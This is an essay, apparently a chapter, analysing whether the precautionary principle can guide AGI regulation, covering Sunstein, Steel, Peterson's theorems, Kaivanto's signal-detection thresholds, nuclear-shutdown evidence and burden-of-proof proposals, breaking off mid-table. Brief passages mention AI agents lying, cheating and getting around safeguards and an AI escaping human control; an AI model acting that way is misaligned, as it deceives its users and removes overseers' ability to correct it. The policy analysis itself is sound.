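Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that the principle is incoherent in its strongest forms, because it condemns the same steps that it requires. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* illustrates the objection with climate change. If countries do not cut their emissions, many people will probably die, so the principle requires cuts. But cutting emissions could cause economic changes that also harm many people, so the principle forbids the cuts too.

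The same thing happens with AGI. A ban may deprive patients of a cure or leave AGI development to a less careful government, and licensing only a few developers may entrench their power. If every policy must be shown to be harmless before it is adopted, then both of these are forbidden, and so is letting companies build whatever they like.

This problem has arisen in energy policy. In the early 1990s, opponents of nuclear power invoked the precautionary principle, citing accidents and the unknowable long-term risks of radioactive waste. The industry opened 409 reactors in the 32 years before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, but only 194 in the three decades after it. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* suggests that, given what people now know about climate change, the precautionary choice may have been to build more reactors.

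Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Someone worried about rogue AI sees that the principle forbids building AGI, while someone with a sick child may see that it forbids delaying it.

The strong version for AGI given above escapes the contradiction because it restricts only building or releasing AGI, so it never prohibits a ban on AGI. But its supporters have singled out AGI in advance, and they have to explain why the dangers of AGI should count for more than the dangers of going without it. They could appeal to irreversibility and to society's weakened ability to correct mistakes, but then those arguments would justify the ban, and the principle would add little. Sunstein could no longer object that the rule is incoherent, but he could still object that it is arbitrary.

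### Steel's consistency test

The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to keep a general precautionary principle that does not lead to paralysis. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes a version Steel discusses, under which people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if it could lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Steel adds that a precaution must be proportionate, meaning both consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it, and efficient if no cheaper precaution would satisfy the principle equally well.

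Whether a ban on AGI passes the consistency test depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If it means any event that causes a million deaths, the ban probably fails, since the lack of new medicines could plausibly kill that many people. If it means a permanent loss of society's ability to correct its mistakes, a delay in medical progress doesn't count. A temporary ban would then pass unless it could plausibly lead to such a loss, for example by giving one government permanent control of the technology. Testing AGI before release might pass too, and if it protected people equally well, the efficiency requirement would favor it because it costs less.

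This improves on the strong version because it makes people apply the same standard to the precaution as to the danger. But a plausible mechanism is easy to find. Someone could argue that even mandatory testing might slow down the most careful developer, let a careless one build AGI first, and so cause the catastrophe the tests were meant to prevent. If this argument is plausible enough to count, testing fails the standard too. Steel can respond by demanding better evidence of a mechanism, but a stricter standard might also exclude the original worry about AGI. When both a technology and the precaution against it could lead to catastrophe, people need some way to compare how likely each is to cause one.

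### Sunstein's narrower principles

Sunstein would replace the general principle with two narrower ones. One is an irreversible-harm precautionary principle, under which society should be willing to pay extra to avoid a step it could not undo, because it may later learn that the step was a mistake. It should be willing to pay more when the harm is more serious and when it expects to learn more. Seriousness has to matter because almost every decision is irreversible in some respect, even one as minor as holding a meeting, which takes time that a company cannot recover.

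The catastrophic-harm precautionary principle applies to very large disasters, even unlikely ones. At a minimum, regulators should count the full expected loss from such a disaster instead of ignoring it because it is improbable. That loss should include damage that follows from the initial harm, such as panic and economic collapse. Regulators may also want a margin of safety, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average loss from fire. For example, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 10, and a regulator who adds a 50% margin would pay up to 15 to remove the danger.

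Neither principle leads to paralysis, because both allow regulators to weigh a precaution's costs against its benefits. They can also apply to both sides of a decision. For example, the possibility that a ban on AGI would permanently entrench one government's power counts against the ban. But this flexibility leaves open how large a margin of extra precaution to take. A 50% margin and a 500% margin both fit the catastrophic-harm principle, and they could lead to opposite decisions about AGI. Ordinary expected utility also accounts for much of what the principles recommend, so someone who wants precaution to be a separate rule may find that they add little.

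### Peterson's first theorem and the clause about ties

The philosopher Martin Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proved two theorems meant to show that no rule of that separate kind could work, at least for decisions that might have fatal outcomes. The theorems are about precaution as a decision rule, a rule for choosing between options. They do not apply to using the principle only to reject a bad excuse, as the Rio Declaration does.

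Peterson did not pick one wording of the principle. Instead, he looked for minimal rules that supporters of any version should accept. The rule in the first theorem has two clauses:

- If one option is more likely than another to lead to a catastrophe, choose the other.
- If both are equally likely to lead to a catastrophe, they are equally good.

Peterson combined this rule with several ordinary requirements of rational choice. The important one here, covariance, applies to an option that is more likely to produce a bad outcome than a better one. If swapping the circumstances in which the two outcomes occur makes the better one more likely, covariance requires people to prefer the new option.

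Suppose a developer has two plans for releasing an AI system. What happens depends on which of three states of the world is the actual one:

| Plan | State A (60%) | State B (39%) | State C (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Small loss | Gain | Catastrophe |
| Y | Gain | Small loss | Catastrophe |

Both plans have a 1% chance of catastrophe, so the precautionary rule ranks them as equally good. But Y is better, because it has a 60% chance of a gain and X has only a 39% chance. If a gain is worth 100, a small loss −10 and a catastrophe −1,000, the expected utility is 23 for X and 46.1 for Y. Covariance also requires the developer to prefer Y, so it contradicts the precautionary rule.

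The contradiction comes entirely from the clause about ties. Without it, the precautionary rule does not settle the choice between X and Y, so the developer can choose Y for its better odds of a gain. More generally, someone could first minimize the chance of catastrophe and then break ties by expected utility. This procedure satisfies both the first clause and covariance, because making a better outcome more likely and a worse one less likely never increases the chance of catastrophe.

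Supporters of precaution have little reason to accept the clause about ties. It appears in none of the three wordings above, and a person can be very afraid of catastrophe and still care about other things. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) proves a more general form of the theorem but concedes in a footnote that supporters of precaution might reject this clause. The first theorem is therefore a good argument against caring only about the chance of catastrophe, but not against precaution in general.

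### The second theorem

The rule in Peterson's second theorem has no clause about ties. It also excludes trivial cases. Under this rule, people should reject the option that is more likely to lead to catastrophe, provided that:

- the two options' catastrophes are equally bad;
- neither catastrophe is negligibly unlikely; and
- the rejected option is "sufficiently" more likely to lead to one.

Peterson leaves "negligibly" and "sufficiently" vague so that supporters can set their own thresholds. According to Stefánsson, Steel accepts that this rule follows from Steel's version of the principle.

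The theorem combines the rule with an "Archimedean" condition, named after a similar condition in standard utility theory. The idea is that people should accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits. In Peterson's version, if a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe exactly makes up for it. Boyer-Kassem illustrates this with an option equally likely to yield +10, +5, −5 or −10. The option gets worse if the chance of +10 falls from 25% to 15% and the chance of +5 rises from 25% to 35%. It returns to its original value if the chance of −10 also falls to 15% and the chance of −5 rises to 35%.

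Stewart shows that a much weaker condition is enough. There only has to be one pair of options for which it is acceptable to choose the one with the sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe. Both options must have the same possible outcomes, only one of which is a catastrophe, and none of the outcomes may be negligibly unlikely. Here is a possible pair:

| Plan | Large benefit (100) | Modest benefit (10) | Catastrophe (−1,000) | Expected utility |
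|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 89% | 1% | 8.9 |
| Ambitious | 60% | 38% | 2% | 43.8 |

If a 2% risk is sufficiently greater than a 1% risk, the precautionary rule excludes the ambitious plan. Anyone who finds that plan acceptable because it has a much better chance of a large benefit has to reject the rule. Raising the threshold may avoid the conflict in this case, but a larger benefit could make an even larger risk acceptable.

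Put this way, the theorem is almost obvious, because a rule without exceptions is inconsistent with an exception. Boyer-Kassem makes a similar complaint about Peterson's original theorem, and adds that a principle can conflict with other principles without being incoherent itself. A supporter could consistently refuse every such trade-off, however large the benefit. Some people would accept refusing when the risk is human extinction. Refusing is much harder to accept for lesser catastrophes, because societies routinely allow small chances of terrible accidents in exchange for electricity, chemicals and air travel.

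### Small steps and separate decisions

Most supporters of the precautionary principle accept some trade-offs. Stefánsson considers two ways the principle could allow them, and finds problems with both.

A version of the precautionary principle that ignores small enough increases in catastrophic risk can produce circular preferences. Suppose a company plans ten successive AI models, each of which raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and brings a worthwhile benefit. If only increases of at least half a point count, the company prefers the first new model to its existing one, the second to the first, and so on up to the tenth. But the tenth model is a full point more dangerous than the existing one, so the rule also requires the company to prefer the existing one to the tenth. These preferences violate transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B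 to C also prefers A to C.

This is a practical problem for regulators who assess AI one model at a time. Each release might look almost as safe as the last, even though nobody would have agreed to the total increase in risk at the start. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline would reveal the increase, but regulators would still have to decide when the benefits justified it.

The other way is to ignore any catastrophic risk that falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and two companies each want to release a system with a 0.6% chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator who assesses the systems separately would approve both, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 1.2%, which exceeds the threshold. Stefánsson concludes that regulators would have to evaluate all their present and future policies together, which is impossible.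 They could instead give all AI developers a shared risk budget and deduct each new system's risk from it, but someone would have to measure those risks and stop developers in other countries from exceeding the budget.

### Deep uncertainty and incommensurable values

One of Boyer-Kassem's three objections to Peterson's second theorem is that it requires a list of everything that might happen, whereas precaution matters most when there is no such list. Before scientists discovered that certain refrigerants were destroying the ozone layer, nobody could have included this outcome in a comparison of refrigerants. The same goes for harms from AGI that nobody has thought of. Stewart replies that the outcomes on the list can be vague and provisional, and that a precautionary principle is of little use without any idea of what it should prevent. A regulator could, for example, include "some catastrophe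 that nobody has foreseen" as an outcome. This meets the theorem's formal requirement, but the regulator must still judge which policy makes such a catastrophe more likely, which is hard.

Another objection is that Peterson's rule compares options only by the probability of each option's most likely fatal state. In Boyer-Kassem's example, a repair team has to choose between two ways of fixing a leaking nuclear plant. To add some numbers, suppose that method X kills the team in any of five states of the world, each with a probability of 8%, and that method Y kills the team in a single state with a probability of 15%. Under this rule, the team should choose X because 8% is less than 15%, even though X has a 40% chance of killing them.

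Boyer-Kassem is right that no supporter of precaution should want such a rule. But Stewart's version avoids the problem by adding up all the states that lead to the same catastrophe. It covers only options with a single catastrophic outcome each, and a broader precautionary principle would presumably give the same results in those cases. The theorem still holds with this narrower rule, so the flaw in Peterson's comparison is not enough to defend the principle.

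Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is about incommensurable values, which have no common scale. If no amount of economic benefit can make up for mass death, it makes no sense to look for the exact reduction in one that balances a change in the other. Stewart gives an example from AI policy in which slowing AI research might help prevent human extinction but might also delay major improvements in the lives of millions. Peterson (2017) defended the original argument in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. Peterson also suggested extending it to incommensurable options, but Boyer-Kassem doubted that this was possible.

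Stewart's theorems do extend it. To allow for deep uncertainty, Stewart drops the assumption that people can always say which of two events is more likely. Instead, one event counts as more likely than another only if every probability estimate that the decision-maker takes seriously agrees. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that a pair of AI systems will cause a catastrophe:

| Expert | System X | System Y |
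|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| B | 1% | 3% |
| C | 5% | 9% |

The three experts' estimates for X differ by a factor of fifty, but they all think Y is more dangerous. That agreement is enough for the precautionary rule to apply, and for the theorem to apply to the rule. If a fourth expert thought X was more dangerous, neither system would count as more likely to cause a catastrophe. The theorem would then not be a problem for the rule, but only because the rule would favor neither system. The rule would also favor neither option if experts disagreed about whether slowing AI makes the world safer.

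Stewart allows for incommensurable values by assuming only that people can say which options are acceptable, without ranking them all from best to worst. Suppose a government can release AGI widely, license it to a few companies or ban it. Release is best for economic growth and worst for safety, a ban is the reverse, and licensing is in the middle on both. A government that cannot weigh growth against safety might accept any option that ranks first on either value. It would then accept either release or a ban, without thinking them equally good. Incommensurability does not by itself avoid the contradiction, because the second theorem needs only one acceptable trade-off, not a common scale for all values.

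Boyer-Kassem's point holds in a narrower form. Someone who accepts no trade-off between catastrophe and ordinary benefits will reject even Stewart's condition, and can keep the precautionary rule. But they must reject the trade-off for every possible pair of options, including those where the extra risk is small and the benefit is enormous, and not merely call the two values incommensurable.

### Precaution as a second step

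If precaution cannot be a rule without exceptions, it might still have a smaller role. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Peterson would use it to guide beliefs instead of actions, for example by preferring false alarms to missed dangers. Stewart would still use it to guide actions, but only after people have considered the trade-offs.

Stewart's procedure starts with a set of probability estimates that the decision-maker takes seriously. The decision-maker first keeps every option that has the highest expected utility on at least one of these estimates, and discards the rest. They then work out the lowest expected utility of each remaining option across all the estimates, and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. If there is only one estimate, the procedure is the same as maximizing expected utility.

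Take the developer from earlier who could launch a system now, test it first or never launch it. Suppose everyone agrees on an 8% chance of a hazard that tests would find, but estimates of the chance of a hazard that tests would miss range from 1% to 15%. The expected utilities are:

| Chance of a missed hazard | Launch now | Wait and test | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 71.1 | 0 |
| 5% | −43 | 27.5 | 0 |
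| 15% | −153 | −81.5 | 0 |

Launching now is not the best option on any estimate, so the developer discards it. Testing is best on the lower estimates and never launching is best on the highest, so the developer keeps both for the second step. The expected utility of testing could be as low as −81.5, while that of never launching is always 0. The developer therefore chooses never to launch.

The philosopher Paul Bartha and colleagues have proposed the opposite order, in which people avoid catastrophe first and maximize expected utility afterwards. On a strict reading, the developer would then never launch, even if the chance of a missed hazard were one in a billion, because not launching eliminates that chance. Stewart's order is less extreme because it uses precaution only to choose between options that a reasonable person might choose on a straightforward cost-benefit calculation.

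However, Stewart's order can eliminate a good compromise. Suppose the government choosing between release, licensing and a ban gives release an expected utility of 200 on the most optimistic estimate of the danger and 0 on the most pessimistic. A ban gets 0 and 200, and licensing gets 95 on both. Halfway between the two estimates, release and a ban are each worth 100, and on every other estimate one of them is worth more than that. Licensing is therefore never the best option, and the first step removes it. But many people would call licensing the precautionary choice, because it is the only option with an expected utility above 0 on both estimates.

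The outcome also depends heavily on which estimates the developer takes seriously. If the developer had reason to dismiss any estimate above 5%, testing would be the best option under every remaining estimate, and precaution would not affect the choice. A single credible estimate of 15% is enough to change the decision from testing the system to abandoning it.

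## How much evidence is needed and who must supply it

A regulator can mistakenly restrict a safe technology or permit a dangerous one. Demanding more evidence of danger before acting makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely. How much evidence to demand therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be.

### A threshold for restricting AI

Consider a developer who must either launch an AI system or never launch it. Let *p* be the probability that the system is harmful, *B* the benefit of launching it if it is safe, and *H* the loss if it is not. Never launching is worth 0, and the expected utility of launching is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*. Launching is worse than never launching when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which gives the rule:

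restrict when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

In the earlier example of a developer with a new system, *B* was 100 and *H* was 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9.1%. The two kinds of hazard had a combined probability of 10%, which is why launching at once was slightly worse than never launching. The threshold would fall to about 1% if the loss were 10,000 and rise to 50% if it were 100.

Milder precautions are justified at a lower probability of hazard, because less is lost if they turn out to be unnecessary. Testing the system first meant a loss of only 10, so if the tests were sure to catch any hazard, they would be worth requiring once the chance of a hazard passed 1%.

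The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out what a standard of proof implies about how bad each outcome would be. A regulator who waits until harm is more likely than not is using a threshold of 50%, which makes sense only if the disaster would be no worse than losing the benefits. US criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, equates with a probability above 99%. A regulator who required that much proof of harm before restricting AI would be treating the loss of its benefits as at least 99 times worse than the disaster. Requiring 99% confidence that AI is safe before permitting it implies that the disaster would be 99 times worse than losing the benefits. The strictest versions of the precautionary principle require certainty that no harm will occur, which no finite loss could justify.

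### Counting both mistakes

Some opponents of the precautionary principle want to replace or balance it with an "innovation principle". Kaivanto argues that weak versions of the two are compatible, because each requires regulators to consider a consequence they might otherwise overlook, and regulators can consider both. Under a weak precautionary principle, they consider the harm from permitting something dangerous, even before the danger is certain. Under a weak innovation principle, like the one a European industry group has promoted since 2013, they consider the benefits lost by blocking something safe.

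Kaivanto combines the two costs using signal detection theory, a method for deciding how strong a signal must be before someone acts on it. Suppose a test gives a worrying result that is *k* times as likely to come from a harmful system as from a safe one. If *p* is the probability of harm before the test, the regulator should restrict the system when:

*k* > (1 − *p*)*B* / *pH*

With *B* at 100 and *H* at 1,000, the evidence needed to change the decision is as follows:

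| Chance of harm before the test | Decision without a test | Result that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Permit | A warning 100 times as likely from a harmful system |
| 5% | Permit | A warning about twice as likely from a harmful system |
| 20% | Restrict | A reassuring result 2.5 times as likely from a safe system |
| 50% | Restrict | A reassuring result 10 times as likely from a safe system |

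At a 5% chance of harm, even a weak warning justifies restricting the system. At 0.1% or 50%, only strong evidence would change the decision. If the available tests are too crude to provide it, the regulator should immediately permit the system at 0.1% or restrict it at 50%. Kaivanto calls these decisions green and red lights. Between them is an amber light, under which the regulator waits and monitors because the next result could change the decision. If people do not trust the scientists who run the tests, the amber range disappears. Each interest group then follows its own view of the costs, and the public splits into opposing camps.

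Strong versions of the two principles conflict. The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, has argued that "speculative concerns" should not hold back AI's concrete benefits, while the strictest precautionary rules would forbid AI until someone proved it harmless. Each side treats one mistake, either blocking useful AI or allowing harmful AI, as if no benefit could make up for it, so neither weighs the two against each other.

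According to Kaivanto, regulatory sandboxes apply both weak principles. In a sandbox, companies try out a product on a small scale for a limited time while a regulator watches. The UK's medicines regulator runs one for AI medical devices. Keeping the trial small limits the damage a mistake can do, and both the company and the regulator learn from the results. But Kaivanto thinks sandboxes do not suit foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, because they have so many uses that nobody can credibly estimate how bad a mistake would be. AGI would have even more uses, and if it could escape human control, the damage would not be limited to the trial. Regulators should still consider both kinds of mistake with AGI, but they would have to guess *B*, *H* and *p*.

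### Why the evidence comes late

In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. Early on, people can easily change a technology but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Builders could easily have chosen other materials before they filled schools and offices with asbestos, but removing it has cost a great deal.

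*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves faster than researchers can gather evidence about it. The newsletter One Giant Leap explains in *The AI evidence dilemma* that waiting for perfect evidence is not always possible, but acting on too little has its own risks.

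Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, gives an example of how quickly evidence goes out of date. In 2025 METR published a randomized trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When researchers tried to study the tools of late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants were so reluctant to work without AI that some dropped out and others changed which tasks they worked on.

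Science is also slow for good reasons. Cotra compares it to a court, which excludes rumors that a sensible person might take into account. Strict rules of evidence let people who started with different beliefs agree on the result, but following them takes time. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and scientists took about eighty more years to reach a consensus. Cotra doesn't want governments to relax these standards in general, because looser ones would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than good AI rules.

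Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, expects people to keep disagreeing about the most basic questions of AI safety until it is too late to change course. Writing in TIME in October 2026, Irving predicted that our actions over the next two to ten years would determine the outcome, and called for a pause now. If Irving is right about the timing, waiting for a decisive answer amounts to deciding to continue development. Whether a pause is the right choice still depends on the probabilities and on what would be lost either way. But at Irving's estimate of a 50% chance that everyone dies, the threshold formula favors restriction unless AI's benefits would outweigh everyone's death.

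Cotra is more hopeful that scientists will agree in time. Researchers have already seen thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards, and they might reach a consensus faster as AI speeds up. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

Incidents like these could justify action even without a consensus. According to the table above, someone who starts out believing there is a 5% chance of harm needs only a sign that is twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not. But it is hard to agree on that ratio. One researcher may see a cheating agent as an early sign of a problem that will grow as AI becomes more capable, while another may see an ordinary bug that developers will fix. Both would expect some cheating now, so observing it does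 little to settle which of them is right.

### Missed warnings

The best-known study of missed warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001. The agency asked an expert on each of 14 hazards when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what regulators then did or failed to do. Reports of injuries from radiation date from 1896. The first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, but the European Union did not agree on a full ban until 1999. Governments responded faster to CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. The first clear warning came in 1974, and countries signed a treaty to limit them 13 years later, in 1987. Irving thinks people have less than 13 years to deal with AI.

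The agency partly blames the way costs are distributed. Prevention usually has visible, near-term costs for particular companies, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, more widely spread and further off. A second volume, published in 2013, added 20 case studies, according to UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*. One chapter of that volume, *More or less precaution?*, also criticizes scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

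These histories show that ignoring a warning can be disastrous, but not how often warnings are right. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that every case in the first volume is a missed warning, and that most contributors had already been closely involved in their subjects. The agency could have written the same 14 chapters whether those were the only correct alarms out of 20 that scientists had raised over the past century or out of 2,000. Regulators should have acted on nearly every alarm in the first case, but would have needed to be far more selective in the second.

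### False alarms

While preparing the first volume, the agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm.

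They counted a case as genuine only if regulators had taken action against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met this test:

- the US government's 1976 program to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu;
- a 1977 US rule requiring cancer warnings on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people;
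- US regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills bacteria; and
- a 1971 US decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned in force.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. The evidence on another third was still unsettled. Most of the rest were either scares that regulators had never acted on, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, or precautions that would have created a new risk.

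The 1976 swine flu program shows that a precaution can be reasonable even if the threat never materializes. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million for vaccines. The two most recent flu pandemics had cost the US $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could prevent a repeat of the less costly one, it was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 3.5%. The virus never returned. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the program after reports of a rare nerve disease, which was more common among vaccinated people. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases, including six deaths. One adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until there was a clearer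 sign of a pandemic, but other officials thought distributing it would then take too long.

We can't tell from Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms in 88 cases how often precautions turn out to be mistaken. They started from complaints about regulation, most of which came from a few sources, and nobody knows how many precautions, good or bad, attracted no complaint. Their standard for a false alarm is also hard to meet. If even half of the roughly 30 unsettled cases turned out to be unnecessary regulation, there would be nearly 20 false alarms. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to the original version of the review, partly because it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and unproven statistical associations as causes, so that a risk that doesn't exist can count as real.

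The definition of a false alarm also leaves out cases where the danger is real but the precaution does more harm than the danger would. Hansen and Tickner reject the claim that the US overreacted to nuclear power, because accidents and radioactive waste were real risks and high costs also discouraged construction. But those risks could still have been smaller than the risks of avoiding nuclear power.

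### Nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan stopped all its reactors and replaced their output with fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) found in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* that people used less energy because of the higher prices, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result.

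An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), estimated that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident, a claim left out of the later abstract. Neidell and colleagues explained the comparison in a brief for the Cato Institute, a US think tank. No deaths had yet been directly attributed to radiation, though projections put the eventual total at 130, and the evacuation had killed an estimated 1,232 people. If the effect they measured held nationwide, deaths from higher prices would probably exceed those from the accident within four years.

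Most of the deaths attributed to the accident in this comparison came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. Shutting down the other reactors could prevent deaths only from future accidents, so the case for it depends on how many people those accidents would have killed if the reactors had kept running. The Fukushima death toll is not a measure of that number.

A more relevant comparison is Germany's shutdown of more than half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data on power plants and a machine learning model to estimate how the country would have produced its electricity without the phase-out. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They put the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air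 pollution, and concluded that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

An earlier version of the study, which Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes, estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year. If lives were the only consideration, the phase-out would make sense only if it prevented more than 1,100 accident deaths a year on average, equivalent to one accident killing 11,000 people every ten years.

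These two studies measure the harm from precaution much better than a list of alleged scares, but they cover a single technology after a single accident. The shutdowns were deadly because the main substitute was fossil fuel. If Germany had replaced its reactors with wind and solar power, far fewer people would have died from air pollution. A delay to AGI would leave people with today's technology, and the harm would depend on what AGI would have done for them. We cannot estimate *p* for AGI from the historical record, because nobody has taken a random sample of early warnings and checked how each one turned out.

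### The burden of proof in current proposals

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be, while the burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The burden may matter more for AGI, since the evidence could stay inconclusive for years.

Two current proposals place the burden of proof on opposite sides. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft AI bill in the US Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

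| | Statement on Superintelligence | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| If the evidence is inconclusive | Nobody may develop superintelligence | The developer may go ahead |
| Who has to make the case | Those who want to build it | The government |
| What they have to show | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | An imminent catastrophic risk |

The statement's demand for consensus is not excessive if the possible loss is human extinction. If consensus meant that nearly all experts put the chance of catastrophe below 1%, the threshold formula would support that standard whenever the loss was at least 99 times the benefit. But experts' current estimates run from about zero to over 95%, and a few determined skeptics might prevent a consensus even if superintelligence were safe. Public support is not evidence of safety, but there is a case for requiring it because the public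 would bear most of the harm and so should have a say in whether to take the risk.

A ban on development could also prevent researchers from finding out that the ban was a mistake. US regulators stopped approving new uses of food irradiation in the late 1960s, but laboratories kept testing irradiated food on animals. By 1982 regulators had more than 400 studies to review. They considered only five good enough to support safety on their own, but they began approving new uses again in 1983. If building superintelligence were banned, researchers could not run equivalent tests on it. The evidence would have to come from theory and weaker systems, and if that never convinced enough scientists, the ban would be permanent.

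Anthropic's draft would make false alarms rare and stop a government from using a vague fear of AI as an excuse to control companies it disliked. But the word "imminent" could exclude the dangers that most justify precaution. A gradual loss of human influence might never be imminent, and an AI about to escape human control might do so before a court could hear the case. If judges also required the catastrophe to be more likely than not, they would in effect be treating it as no worse than losing the model's benefits.

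The government would also have to prove its case using information the developer holds. Developers can usually test their own models more cheaply and thoroughly than anyone else, which is a reason to make them supply the evidence, as drug companies do when they pay for clinical trials. But a developer that designs its own tests has an incentive to choose easy ones, so someone independent should set the tests and judge the results.

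The burden of proof also determines who benefits from uncertainty. Hansen and Tickner describe companies that recruited reputable scientists to cast doubt on evidence that their products were harmful. That strategy works when regulators have to prove harm. If developers had to prove that their AI was safe, their opponents would have the same incentive to exaggerate doubts.

A government could adopt both proposals, because the statement covers only superintelligence. It could ban superintelligence and still require a court order to block any lesser model. But someone would have to decide whether a new system was superintelligent, and the law would need to specify what happens when nobody can tell.

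The burden of proof could also be divided. Critics would first have to show a credible way for a model to cause a catastrophe, and the developer would then have to show that its safeguards were adequate. This would prevent baseless fears from stopping a project without letting a developer continue merely because nobody had proved that disaster was coming. An if-then commitment, which ties a protective measure to a stated danger threshold, can work similarly if the threshold is a warning sign rather than proof of danger.

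Whoever bears the burden of proof, people can use the threshold formula to decide who should win an inconclusive case only if they can tell whether the chance of harm, *p*, is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 9.1% and credible estimates of *p* range from 1% to 50%, some estimates favor launching and others favor restriction.

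## Choosing without trustworthy probabilities

Using the threshold formula requires at least a rough estimate of how likely harm is. One way to get one is to treat every possibility as equally likely, which is called the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein considers this arbitrary, because ignorance is no better a reason for equal probabilities than for unequal ones. The result also depends on how the possibilities are divided. For example, a developer who lists three states for a new AI system (safe, a hazard that tests would find, and a hazard that tests would miss) gets a two-thirds chance of a hazard, but would get one half by listing only "safe" and "hazardous".

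Decision theorists have proposed several rules that avoid this problem. Some use no probabilities at all, and others use a range of them.

### Four rules applied to the launch decision

In the earlier example, the developer gains 100 by launching a safe system at once and 90 by testing it first. The developer loses 1,000 by launching a hazardous system, but only 10 if tests find the hazard first. Never launching is always worth 0.

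Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Launching and testing could each lose 1,000, while never launching can't lose anything, so a developer who follows maximin never launches.

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret here is a number, not a feeling:

regret = utility of the best option in the actual state − utility of the chosen option

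If the system is safe, never launching has a regret of 100, because the developer could have gained 100. If tests would miss a hazard, launching and testing both have a regret of 1,000. These are the largest regrets for each option, so a developer who minimizes the largest regret again never launches.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed taking the best outcome into account as well. The developer picks a weight α between 0 and 1 to express how optimistic to be, and scores each option as:

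α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome

Launching scores 1,100α − 1,000, which is above zero when α is more than about 0.91. Testing scores 1,090α − 1,000, which is lower than the score for launching whenever α is above zero. An optimistic enough developer launches at once, and a less optimistic one never launches.

Maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on a formal footing in 1989, brings probabilities back. The developer works out each option's expected utility on every set of probabilities that seems credible, and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Suppose everyone agrees that the system has a 90% chance of being safe, but nobody knows how the other 10% divides between the two kinds of hazard. If *m* is the chance of a hazard that tests would miss, the expected utility of testing is:

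0.9 × 90 − 10 × (0.1 − *m*) − 1,000*m* = 80 − 990*m*

This falls below zero when *m* exceeds about 8.1%. The developer tests first if the highest credible value of *m* is below that, and never launches if it is above.

| Score under each rule | Launch now | Wait and test | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|
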